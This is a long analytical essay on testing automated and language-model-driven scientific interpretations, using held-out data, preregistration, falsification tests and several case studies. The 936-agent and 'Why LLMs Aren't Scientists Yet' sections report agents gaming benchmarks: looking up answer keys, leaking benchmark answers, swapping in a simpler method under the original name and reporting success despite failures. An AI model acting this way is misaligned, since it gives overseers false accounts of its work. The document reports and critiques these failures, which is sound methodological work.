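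Suppose the researchers had given the interpretation a 20 per cent chance of being right. A pass would raise that to 85 per cent, and a failure would lower it to between 1 and 2 per cent. When they ran the test, 5 of the 40 responded poorly, so the interpretation failed even though the pattern had replicated.

The researchers also take a second sample from each patient and test it immediately, and 33 of the 40 readings are normal. This supports one of the explanations they had listed in advance, that the original samples were delayed. But the delay doesn't explain why these patients return to hospital. Perhaps the slowest samples come from distant clinics, where patients get less follow-up care. Testing this new interpretation would require new patients.

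Even a pass would have counted only against the two rivals in the table, not against an explanation that nobody had thought of. An interpreter may be more useful for listing rivals in step 2 than for writing the original explanation.

### Random rows, other sites and later dates

Researchers can hold out evidence by setting aside random rows, a whole site or a later period. The held-out data can only reveal a fault that affects it differently from the rest of the data. Random rows from the hospital in the example would have the same delays as the other rows because they depend on the same laboratory and delivery van. A second hospital that tests blood on the ward would not have those delays, so the pattern might vanish there. A split by date would help if the first hospital had bought a faster analyser between the two periods.

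Random splits still help catch patterns that the engine found by luck, as long as all of a patient's visits go on the same side of the split. Holding out a site or a period is usually a harder test, but a real effect can also fail it. For example, an effect that occurs only in older patients may not show up at a second hospital that mostly treats younger ones.

Researchers can withhold test data from the engine, but if the data were published years ago, the language model interpreting the output may have been trained on them or on reports of the results. Splitting the data now can't undo this training-data contamination.

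Chemistry has this problem because many of its standard datasets are old and public. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models predicted the weights of molecules almost perfectly from their structures written as text, but failed once the experimenters applied a simple mathematical transformation to the weights. The suggested reason is that the models used shortcuts, such as the length of the text, instead of working from the structure. They could also have failed this way if they had memorized the published weights.

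The safest test data are therefore measurements that nobody had made when the model's training ended, and the model shouldn't have web access during the test. In the blood example, the 40 hormone tests meet this standard, but the 6,000 old records might not if the hospital had already published a paper on them.

### Asking the same test set too often

A test set also loses its value if researchers keep consulting it. Suppose the outcomes of 1,000 held-out patients are decided by coin toss. An analyst writes 200 prediction rules that guess at random, checks each one once on these patients, keeps the hundred or so that score above 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote. On these patients, each of the kept rules is right about 51 per cent of the time. The vote is right about 60 per cent of the time, with a p-value below one in a billion, but it would be right only half the time on new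 patients.

The scores carried information about the 1,000 patients in the test set into the final rule, even though the analyst never trained anything on that set and checked each rule only once.

*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) describes DiscoPER, a system whose test for a discovery is much stricter than asking a language model for its opinion. DiscoPER writes a hypothesis and the code to test it. It can adjust the code on training data but may run it only once on a held-out split. A hypothesis counts as a discovery only if it has a p-value of at most 0.05 and meets a minimum effect size on both splits, and if the held-out effect is at least 60 per cent as large as the training effect.

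DiscoPER tests up to 100 hypotheses in a run on the same held-out split. Every five rounds, a language model reads which hypotheses passed and which failed, then suggests where to look next. Those verdicts depend partly on the held-out data, so later hypotheses are no longer fully independent of it. Testing each hypothesis only once doesn't prevent this, though the verdicts probably leak little information because a verdict reveals much less than a score.

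Zhao and colleagues report that the system found 8 of 9 known patterns in wildlife observations from the public. These patterns came from published research that the language model may have read. Both splits also came from the same observers, who presumably photograph more animals on sunny weekends and near footpaths. A pattern caused by those habits would pass on both splits.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" for analysts who need to ask many questions. The analyst never sees the held-out data and sends each question, such as how accurate a rule is, to a program that computes the answer on both the training and held-out data. If the two answers differ by less than a set tolerance, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. The program stops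 answering after a fixed number of these disagreements.

In the coin-toss example, the program would mostly return scores from the training data, so the analyst would learn little about the 1,000 patients. When the analyst submitted the final vote, its held-out score would be close to 50 per cent. The method needs a large held-out set, because the noise would obscure the scores from a small one. It protects only against fitting the sample too closely. If blood samples were delayed on both sides of the split, the training and held-out scores would agree, and the program would not detect the problem.

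### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist when researchers commit to their analysis. This safeguard fails when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling thousands of texts, because a researcher can run the model privately as often as they like before registering. Baumann and colleagues found that trying different models and prompts can produce almost any conclusion.

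*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes using a model that nobody can have tried because it has not been released yet. The researcher chooses the prompts and settings using current models, then registers them along with a rule for which future models qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researcher runs the analysis on it and reports the result.

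Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, though presumably none were. In the other, models read food diaries from 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The second day was correct about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day at least 53 per cent of the time.

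Most hacks failed on the next model released (17 of 23 with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the diaries). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment in March 2026 and testing the first qualifying model released afterwards. Six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on the new one.

These figures are hard to interpret because the threshold was low enough for many combinations to pass. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach 53 per cent nearly a third of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable diary results (24 per cent) met the threshold. After a successful hack, the same combination met it again on the next model in 27 per cent of cases. The protocol is meant to give an advantage on the next model, but choosing a combination because it had worked before gave almost none. Only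 two of the 184 results reached 59 per cent, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance.

With the reviews, previous success did help. A combination that had hacked one model hacked the next 26 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for all combinations.

The protocol adds little delay. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, the median wait for the next qualifying model was about ten days. A researcher could use the same approach for an interpreter by registering the prompt and the pass rule, then having the next model write the interpretations. However, newer models are usually trained on newer text, so a test on data published last year may be free of contamination for today's model but not for the next one.

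### Turning an interpretation into a measurement

When a language model's interpretation is a paragraph about adrenal glands, a researcher has to work out what would test it. Some systems avoid this step by asking the model for something a computer can measure directly.

Zheng, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Synthesis, Inference and Explanation*, do this for molecules with a system called LLM4SD. A language model proposes rules for predicting a property, such as whether a drug can pass from the blood into the brain. It draws some rules from the literature it was trained on, for instance that the molecule should have a molecular weight below 450, and others from labelled examples. The researchers turn each rule into a short program that calculates a number for any molecule, then train a conventional model, such as a collection of decision trees, to predict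 the property from these numbers. The trees can ignore a rule that doesn't help predict the property, even if the language model gives a convincing argument for it.

The rules were useful on average across 58 prediction tasks. In physiology, the system scored 76.6 for ranking molecules correctly, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 74.4 for the best specialised neural network. In a comparison of the two sources, rules from memory and rules from examples each scored about 72 alone and 76 together, so the two sources contributed different information.

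Zheng and colleagues also tested individual rules from eight of the tasks. About 85 per cent of the rules from memory and 91 per cent of those from examples were statistically significant. This is less impressive for the largest dataset, where a correlation of only 0.006 would be significant because there are 133,885 molecules.

About 17 per cent of the rules that the model inferred from examples were significant but did not appear in the literature that the researchers and outside experts checked. Co-author Geoff Webb said in an interview for *Large Language Model Predicts, as Well as Explains, Molecular Properties* (Borfitz, 2025) that the method "goes beyond simply repeating information". That 17 per cent is the best evidence for his claim, though a literature search can miss material that was in a model's training data.

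One unfamiliar rule was that a carbonyl group, a carbon atom with a double bond to an oxygen atom, helps predict whether a molecule enters the brain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the group affects the molecule's cross-section. The decision trees tested whether carbonyl groups predict entry, but not this explanation.

Movva and colleagues apply a similar idea to text. Their system, HypotheSAEs, uses a sparse autoencoder to break each text into features and selects those that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. GPT-4o then reads texts in which a feature is active and describes what they share, for example "asks a question directly to the reader". To test the description, a smaller model marks which held-out texts fit it. This model works from the words of the description, so a description that misrepresents the feature will tend to predict the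 outcome badly.

Movva and colleagues prove how much a description can lose. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

|*S*(description) − *S*(feature)| ≤ (1 − the lower of recall and precision) ÷ (the share of texts without it)

Recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits. The share at the end is either the share of texts that don't fit the description or the share in which the feature is inactive, whichever is smaller. Suppose a feature is active in 5 per cent of texts and changes the outcome by 0.30, and its description has a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.90. The difference that the description predicts can then fall short of 0.30 by at most 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or 0.16, so it must be at least 0.14.

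*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* tested 60 descriptions, 20 each for headlines, restaurant reviews and congressional speeches. On held-out texts, 45 were significant after correction for the number tested, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. This success is meaningful because the descriptions could have failed the test.

Predicting held-out data accurately doesn't show that the descriptions identify causes. The headline data come from experiments in which a website randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. A higher click rate must therefore be due to the headline, but two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the difference described may not be the cause. A description can also predict well without explaining anything. For example, one of the competing methods found that low restaurant ratings go with reviews that express "disappointment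 with the overall dining experience".

Researchers who study neural networks' internals score their labels in much the same way, by having a language model predict a feature's activity from its label. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* criticizes this score because a low value may mean that the label is poor, that the language model used it poorly, or that the feature has no simple meaning. A high score is also ambiguous, since the labels that Heap and colleagues tested scored well even on networks that had learned nothing.

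### Falsification tests in sequence

Most interpretations can't be tested with a single measurement. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that looks for several consequences of a hypothesis and tests them in sequence. The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses.

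In POPPER, one language model agent reads the hypothesis and the column names of the available datasets, but not the data, and proposes a test. A checker then judges whether the test is relevant. If it is, another agent writes the code and calculates a p-value. POPPER combines the results after each test and stops when the evidence is strong enough or it has reached its test limit.

Combining p-values while deciding when to stop testing can inflate false positives, so POPPER converts them into e-values. An e-value is like the payout on a £1 bet against the claim that there is no effect. If there is no effect, the average payout is at most £1. A gambler who stakes all the winnings on the next bet multiplies the payouts together, and the average is still at most £1 whenever the gambler decides to stop. The chance of ever reaching £10 is therefore at most 1 in 10, since a higher chance would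 push the average above £1 for a gambler who stopped there. So a system that accepts a hypothesis when the product of the e-values reaches 10 has a false positive rate of at most 10 per cent.

POPPER uses this conversion, where *κ* is a number between 0 and 1:

e = *κ* × p^(*κ* − 1)

The published example tests the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The example is consistent with *κ* = ½, which makes the e-value 1 ÷ (2√p).

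| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's | None | None | Not given |
| Rare variants of ZAP70 go with differences in immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.78 |

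The first test found nothing and halved the running product. The final product is about half of 2.67 × 23, so POPPER seems to have counted the third test, which gave no p-value, as another failure. The final product was still well above the threshold of 10.

Huang and colleagues measured the false positive rate on datasets with shuffled columns, and statistical power on hypotheses that earlier research supports. The target false positive rate was 10 per cent.

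| Hypotheses | False positive rate | Power | Likelihood ratio of a pass | False positive rate without the relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings from six fields | 10.3% | 63.8% | 6.2 | 13.4% |
| Genes that regulate interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 7.1 | 34.0% |
| Genes that regulate interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 7.0 | 30.0% |

These results are respectable. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who attempted the interleukin-2 task did about as well but took almost ten times as long. The e-values matter too, because the false positive rate was between 17 and 31 per cent when Huang and colleagues combined the p-values by a standard older method. The choice of language model also made a large difference. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and now old model, POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2.

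The mathematical guarantee depends on two assumptions that are hard to check. The first is that the agents' training is independent of the test data. POPPER's biological datasets are public and well studied, so its agents were probably trained on papers about them. Showing the agents only the column names doesn't remove what they learned from those papers.

The second assumption is that each test is a real consequence of the hypothesis and should find nothing if the hypothesis is false. The second test of ZAP70 doesn't seem to meet this requirement, because ZAP70 is active mainly in T cells, immune cells that also produce interleukin-2. Tissues with many T cells would have high activity of both, even if neither affected the other. Three of the researchers reviewed 90 proposed tests and judged that 77 per cent followed strongly from the hypothesis, while the automated checker approved 85 per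 cent.

Shuffling the columns also removes the T cells' influence, so the false positive rate of about 10 per cent applies only to noise. The rate could be much higher for hypotheses that explain a real association by the wrong mechanism.

### The case for adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that reanalysing existing data isn't enough. When an agent writes a program, the program either passes its tests or fails, so each attempt rules something out. But an agent analysing a fixed dataset can keep producing plausible accounts without ruling any out. Fa and Culjak think POPPER is a step forward but object that its "experiments" are further analyses of old databases.

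In one example, two agents analyzed a US health survey from 2017 and 2018. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other had to find no relationship. Both had to make defensible choices. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 extra units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported essentially no change, with a p-value of 0.855.

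The headlines conflict more than the numbers do. The second agent's 95 per cent confidence interval, converted to the same scale, runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, so it includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent found a less precise analysis, which is not evidence against the first. In both results, any effect is tiny on the 27-point depression scale. The example still shows that an agent can choose the conclusion a reader will take away.

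Fa and Culjak propose that when an agent makes a claim without an experiment, it should also report its best attempts to refute that claim. Agents have made this practical, since the one that writes the analysis can also look for confounding, measurement errors and fragile analysis choices with almost no extra work. They would treat the result as a hypothesis until someone runs an experiment.

That last requirement seems too strict. In the example from Congress, speeches from a later year could distinguish between the explanations without anyone intervening. The new data only need to come from a situation in which the explanations lead to different predictions. An experiment is often the surest way to create such a situation, and sometimes the only way. If low wind and good soil always occur together, an agronomist may have to put up a windbreak to separate their effects.

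There is also some evidence that language models work things out better when they can intervene. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to identify three kinds of hidden rules: short programs that turn a list of numbers into a single number, rules for which strings of letters are allowed, and equations for how much a person values different goods. GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10 random examples, even when given up to 100, while statistical methods designed for these tasks kept improving.

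When GPT-4o could choose its own inputs and see the results, it continued to improve. Geng and colleagues then gave the same inputs and results to a second copy of the model, which did worse than the first. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from testing one's own ideas. But the second copy also did not have the written analysis between rounds, so extra reasoning may explain some of the difference. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make better use of examples.

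An interpreter that receives a finished pattern is like the model given random examples. Letting it query the data would probably improve its explanations, but it would then have used those data, so researchers would need to block its access to the test set before the queries begin.

### What sealed evidence costs

The engine can't search the rows in the test set. This matters most for small subgroups. Suppose that 3 per cent of 20,000 patients have the abnormal blood readings, and that the readings raise the true rate of return from 12 to 16 per cent. With all 600 of these patients, a test planned in advance would detect the difference 83 per cent of the time. With 30 per cent of the records held out, the test would have only 180 of them and would detect the difference 39 per cent of the time.

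A failure at such low power is weak evidence against a pattern. If only an increase counts as a pass, a fluke would fail about 97 per cent of the time and the real effect would fail 61 per cent of the time, so a failure lowers the odds that the pattern is real by little more than a third. Researchers who report that the pattern "did not replicate" would be overstating this evidence.

Researchers can underestimate how large the test set needs to be. The automated analysis usually overestimates the effects it picks out, so a test set large enough to detect the estimated effect may be too small to detect the real one. Movva and colleagues held out nearly a third of their headline data to gain statistical power, but they had over 14,000 pairs of headlines to divide.

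When there are too few rows to split, a permutation test or a replay can still check the pattern using all of them, but neither tests the explanation. A small number of well-chosen measurements, such as the hormone test on 40 patients, can test the explanation better than a large held-out set.

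## What happened when outside evidence arrived

Outsiders have examined a few automated discoveries closely enough to tell which parts held up. In one of the best-documented disputes, software interpreted the measurements, though it was not a language model.

### Forty-one new compounds, or none

In November 2023, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley published a paper in *Nature* describing the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Its targets were 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Language models trained on the scientific literature proposed the first recipes. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then recorded the product's X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. Other software used the pattern to decide whether the target had formed and, if not, chose another recipe. After 17 days, the team counted 41 of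 the 58 as made.

The software that analyzed the patterns had no measured patterns for the new compounds, so it used ones simulated from the predicted structures. Those predictions gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, which chemists call disorder. A disordered crystal can have nearly the same pattern as an ordered one, apart from some weak peaks. Software that considers only ordered crystals can therefore mistake a known disordered compound made by the robots for the predicted new one.

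Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and other chemists outside the project examined each product and concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, and the automated analysis of the patterns wasn't yet reliable.

The critics reanalyzed the A-Lab's own diffraction patterns and made no new samples, so their check used the same data as the claim. That did little harm here because the dispute was about how to interpret the patterns, and the critics knew something about disorder that the software didn't take into account. If the robots had mislabelled a jar, reanalyzing the patterns might not have revealed it.

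Ceder replied that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, and that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robots, but it doesn't support the claims about the 41 compounds. In a personal essay, Uzwyshyn describes the argument as the project working as it should. It worked in that chemists could see the patterns and object, but they were volunteers responding after publication, and nothing in the laboratory's own loop would have led to that objection.

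### Grading the statements in a report

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, uses language models to interpret results. Its agents alternate between analysing a dataset and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, then write a report that cites code or a paper for its statements. In the company's paper on Kosmos, outside scientists graded 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4 per cent accurate.

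The graders accepted 85.5 per cent of the statements about data analysis and 82.1 per cent of those about the literature, but only 57.9 per cent of those that combined results into an interpretation. The last figure represents 11 statements out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 per cent. Even so, the gap between interpretation and data analysis is unlikely to be due to chance. If a conclusion needs two such interpretations to both be right, and their errors are independent, it will hold about a third of the time.

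The graders were independent of Kosmos, but Edison ran the audit and chose the reports and graders. The graders also worked from the same datasets and papers as Kosmos. They could find errors by repeating a calculation or opening a cited paper, but they mostly had to rely on their own judgement to assess an interpretation. The 57.9 per cent is therefore the share of interpretations that experts found acceptable, and testing them with new experiments might give a higher or lower figure.

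The company itself warned that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. Checking whether each statement is accurate would not catch this error.

### A match with unpublished experiments

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several agents running on Google's Gemini model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London tested it on a question that they had already answered in unpublished laboratory work.

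The question was about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that can move between bacteria and help spread genes such as those for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but not a tail, the part that a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) uses to attach to a cell and inject DNA. A given tail usually attaches only to certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs occur in several species. The laboratory had found that cf-PICIs use tails from different phages, which lets them enter different hosts. After about two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first.

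This was a prediction in the philosophers' sense, because the experimental results played no part in producing the hypothesis. But the experiments had already shown that the hypothesis was right, so the match tested only the co-scientist, and on a single question written by people who knew the answer. The wording of a question can give away part of the answer, as with the ELISA benchmark question that named both proteins.

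The dispute was about how much the system had left to work out. A 2023 paper from the same laboratory had shown that cf-PICIs take phage tails in order to spread, and the researchers had given the co-scientist that paper. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces were already published, but separately, and that the system had put them together. The missing step was to infer that cf-PICIs take tails from the phages of many species, which is a real inference but a much smaller step than reproducing years of laboratory work.

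If a system that could only recombine the papers it was given would still rank this answer first half the time, then the co-scientist's success gives a likelihood ratio of at most 2 in favour of it being able to do more. The 50 per cent is a guess, and nobody can improve on it without running simpler systems on the same question and papers.

Penadés also said that the system's four other hypotheses made sense, and that the laboratory was pursuing one its researchers had never considered. Testing that hypothesis would be more informative, because nobody could have included the answer in the question given to the system.

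### A repeat array in viral DNA

Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no. A similar question has been harder to settle for *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which Anthropic published on 23 September 2026. It introduced Anthropic's new biology laboratory and a finding that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

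The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), roughly 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

One report described what Anthropic calls ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases). It consists of a known enzyme, a partner gene beside it and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, in which a row of repeats stores the guide sequences that direct an enzyme to its target. The announcement and the technical report make several claims about ART, and the evidence for them varies widely.

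| Claim | Evidence from outside the original search | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats sit beside the enzyme's gene | Other biologists say they had seen them | Not in dispute |
| Infected bacteria copy the repeats into separate RNAs | New measurements in Anthropic's laboratory | Supported |
| Those RNAs direct the enzyme | None yet | Unknown |
| Nobody had noticed the system before | Testimony from other biologists | Disputed |
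| Claude found it autonomously | Logs of the agents' sessions | Supported for the search, not for the later analysis |

The laboratory result is outside evidence. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that human scientists infected bacteria with a Staphylococcus phage and found the array's RNA in distinct units. The agents had only DNA sequences, so this measurement could have contradicted their claim. If the repeats were inert, the scientists could have found no RNA or a continuous smear. The laboratory test and the claim came from the same institution, but the test used different data and instruments.

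Yoon and colleagues then say the result suggests an enzyme "directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs". This goes further than the measurement, because the RNAs might have a function that doesn't involve the enzyme, even though its gene is adjacent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the researchers acknowledge in the technical report that the system's function is unknown and that they "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active". One test would be to look for DNA copies of the array's RNAs in infected cells, then disable the enzyme and see whether the copies disappear.

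Recul's account slightly overstates the evidence when it takes the RNA to show that the repeats are used for something, because cells make some RNA that has no known use. The comparison with CRISPR is weaker still, since it is based on the layout alone. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain the mechanism. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes no one doubting the repeats. It describes a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what the cluster does.

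Outside evidence about the claim to be first arrived within days. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but they hadn't published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART. This is compatible with what both scientists said, since a literature search can't rule out that someone has seen a pattern without publishing it.

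Mestre had also kept drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and wondered whether Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists could not access them. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that his material had been used and wasn't accusing the company of taking his work deliberately. He thought it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

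Mestre's claim that a second group noticed the same repeats makes a software error less likely. But the two groups may well have read the same public sequences, so their agreement is little evidence about the repeats' function. The source of the idea matters much more for the claim about what Claude can do. If Claude had learned of the repeats from Mestre's notes, finding them again would show recall.

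Drawing on the session logs, Yoon and colleagues report that Claude recognised the repeats while examining the DNA directly. They also report that they could trace the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is reasonable evidence that Claude read the repeats from the sequence, though background knowledge may still have made them seem worth reporting. Not every later step was autonomous. As Bot Mutiny notes, the technical report says that people didn't intervene in the search, but that in the second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

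### When 936 agents checked each other

A study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv has hundreds of findings, criticized mostly by agents, whereas the ART case has one finding and many human critics. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from those files and reproduced every one they tested.

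Reviewers that only read the text did much worse. In a journal that the agents founded, referees spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An objection was almost equally likely whether the flaw was hidden or disclosed, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, or less than four cents each.

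The journal's agent editor did better during an outage that stopped the referees, when it read the code of three submissions and found that the code in each did not match the claims. One program looked up the answer key, another received the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

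A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Criticisms labelled "major" overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and those labelled "minor" did so in 24 of 120 (20%). The referees' labels therefore carried some information, but only running the scripts showed which criticisms overturned the conclusion.

These checks all use code, but they test different things. Recomputing a number from saved files tests whether the paper reports it correctly. Reading the program tests whether it does what the paper describes. Running a new script to check an objection tests whether the conclusion holds under a different analysis. The agents' perfect record was on the first check, which is the easiest to pass.

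One of the agents' mistakes shows why a reproduced number can still mislead. Agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when a program sends too many requests, and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. In a hypothetical case, a model solves 80 of 100 tasks in the first round and 5 in the sixth, because the server refused the other 95 requests. An auditor who reruns the counting script will get 5 again, since the files accurately record what happened. But the script treats refused requests as failed attempts, so rerunning it repeats the error.

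The check in this example relies on the same data, code and interpretation of each column as the claim. Repeating the run on another server would have exposed the fault, as would opening a few of the failed attempts, which takes little effort.

Null results caused a more ordinary version of the same problem. Of 552 abstracts that reported them, 68 percent treated a statistically nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. Suppose a training method raises accuracy by 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 3 to a gain of 7. Recomputing those figures would not rule out a useful gain. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions.

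About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. In the largest research thread, most studies diagnosed a problem in a testbed that the agents had built themselves, so a fault in the testbed could affect both the finding and its replication. Two Gemini models, which read only the text, rated the agents' papers higher than 202 human preprints for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, but the advantage came entirely from the first of the 35 laboratories.

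### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

Researchers rarely describe failed projects in enough detail to show where the interpretation went wrong. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) is an exception. It describes a chain of six language model agents built to take machine-learning ideas from conception to paper, with Claude Code writing and running the experiments. Three of the four ideas tried failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth.

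The agents were supposed to train players of the card game Hanabi to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The coding agent kept returning to an outdated software library, even after being told to use another, and wrote simplified versions that it described as prototypes. The project never produced an interpretable result.

The idea for planning under uncertainty was to combine a model of an unpredictable world with a method that searches through possible futures. After training completed less than 1 per cent of its steps in an hour, Claude Code replaced the search with a simpler, standard method but kept the original name. The test was also too easy to favour either the new method or the one it was meant to beat, since both avoided nearly every accident in a small grid world.

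**Learning from a vision model.** A program that learns to control a simulated cart was supposed to improve if it reconstructed an image's meaning instead of its pixels. The agents rebuilt the standard method for comparison but accidentally gave it rewards of zero, so it performed 95 per cent below its published level. Another line of code stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of the program it was meant to train. If the new method had won, the result would have been no evidence that it worked, even if others could reproduce it.

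In the third case, outside evidence had arrived before the experiment began. Trehan and Chopra had asked for opinions from researchers whose papers inspired the idea. One replied that the idea was among the first things their team had tried, and that such methods can miss the fine detail needed for control. An agent that works from published papers may have no way to learn of such an attempt.

The agents tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. They proposed that a jailbreak creates a conflict inside the model, so that repeated answers to the same prompt will vary in meaning. They measured this variation by grouping answers with similar meanings. The method missed 85 to 98 per cent of jailbreaks, and the agents changed the project into a study of why it failed.

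Their explanation, the "consistency confound", was that well-trained models give nearly the same refusal each time, and the detector mistakes this consistency for safety. The accepted paper attributes 73 to 97 per cent of the missed jailbreaks to it. In the agents' revised list of hypotheses, the signs of the confound are many duplicate answers and no more than two groups of meanings. But the detector misses a jailbreak when the answers fall into few groups, so most misses will show those signs whatever the cause, including when a model gives the same harmful answer five times. To test the explanation, someone would have to read the answers and count the refusals.

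Three language model reviewers and one human recommended accepting the paper, and it passed the conference's audit of its code. In the reviews that Trehan and Chopra reproduce, reviewers criticize the paper's limited scope and weak comparisons, though one AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses. None of them mentions that the explanation's main evidence nearly follows from how the detector works. The paper's negative result is better supported, because the agents predicted that the detector would also fail on a second set of jailbreaks, and that prediction could have been wrong.

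The pipeline's own checks caught some problems and missed others. An evaluation agent flagged that the planning method no longer matched its name, and gave the vision project a low score for adherence to its plan. On other occasions, agents reported success despite obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra traced this to evaluators that read the summary files written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. An evaluator that relies on those summaries misses whatever the experimenter left out of them. In the jailbreak project, a person had to point out that some of the output was degenerate.

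Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four ideas with few runs can't establish how common these failures are. People also chose the ideas, picking the fourth because it looked easiest to finish, and stopped most of the failing experiments. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models from 2025. Current models would handle the libraries and time limits far better, but the gap in the evidence for the consistency confound is unrelated to coding skill.

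### The missing denominator

None of these cases shows how often language models' interpretations turn out to be right. A company is more likely to announce a finding that survived its laboratory tests than one that didn't, which is selective reporting at the level of whole projects. The public argument about ART concerns one of the 20 reports the agents wrote. To judge the method, a biologist would also want to know how many of the other 19 Anthropic tested and what the results were.

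Scrutiny is selective too. Chemists reanalysed the A-Lab's products because a famous journal had published a striking claim, and biologists came forward about ART because Anthropic had compared it with CRISPR. A dull, mistaken interpretation in an internal report attracts no critics. Neither disputed nor celebrated cases are therefore a sound basis for estimating how often such interpretations are wrong.

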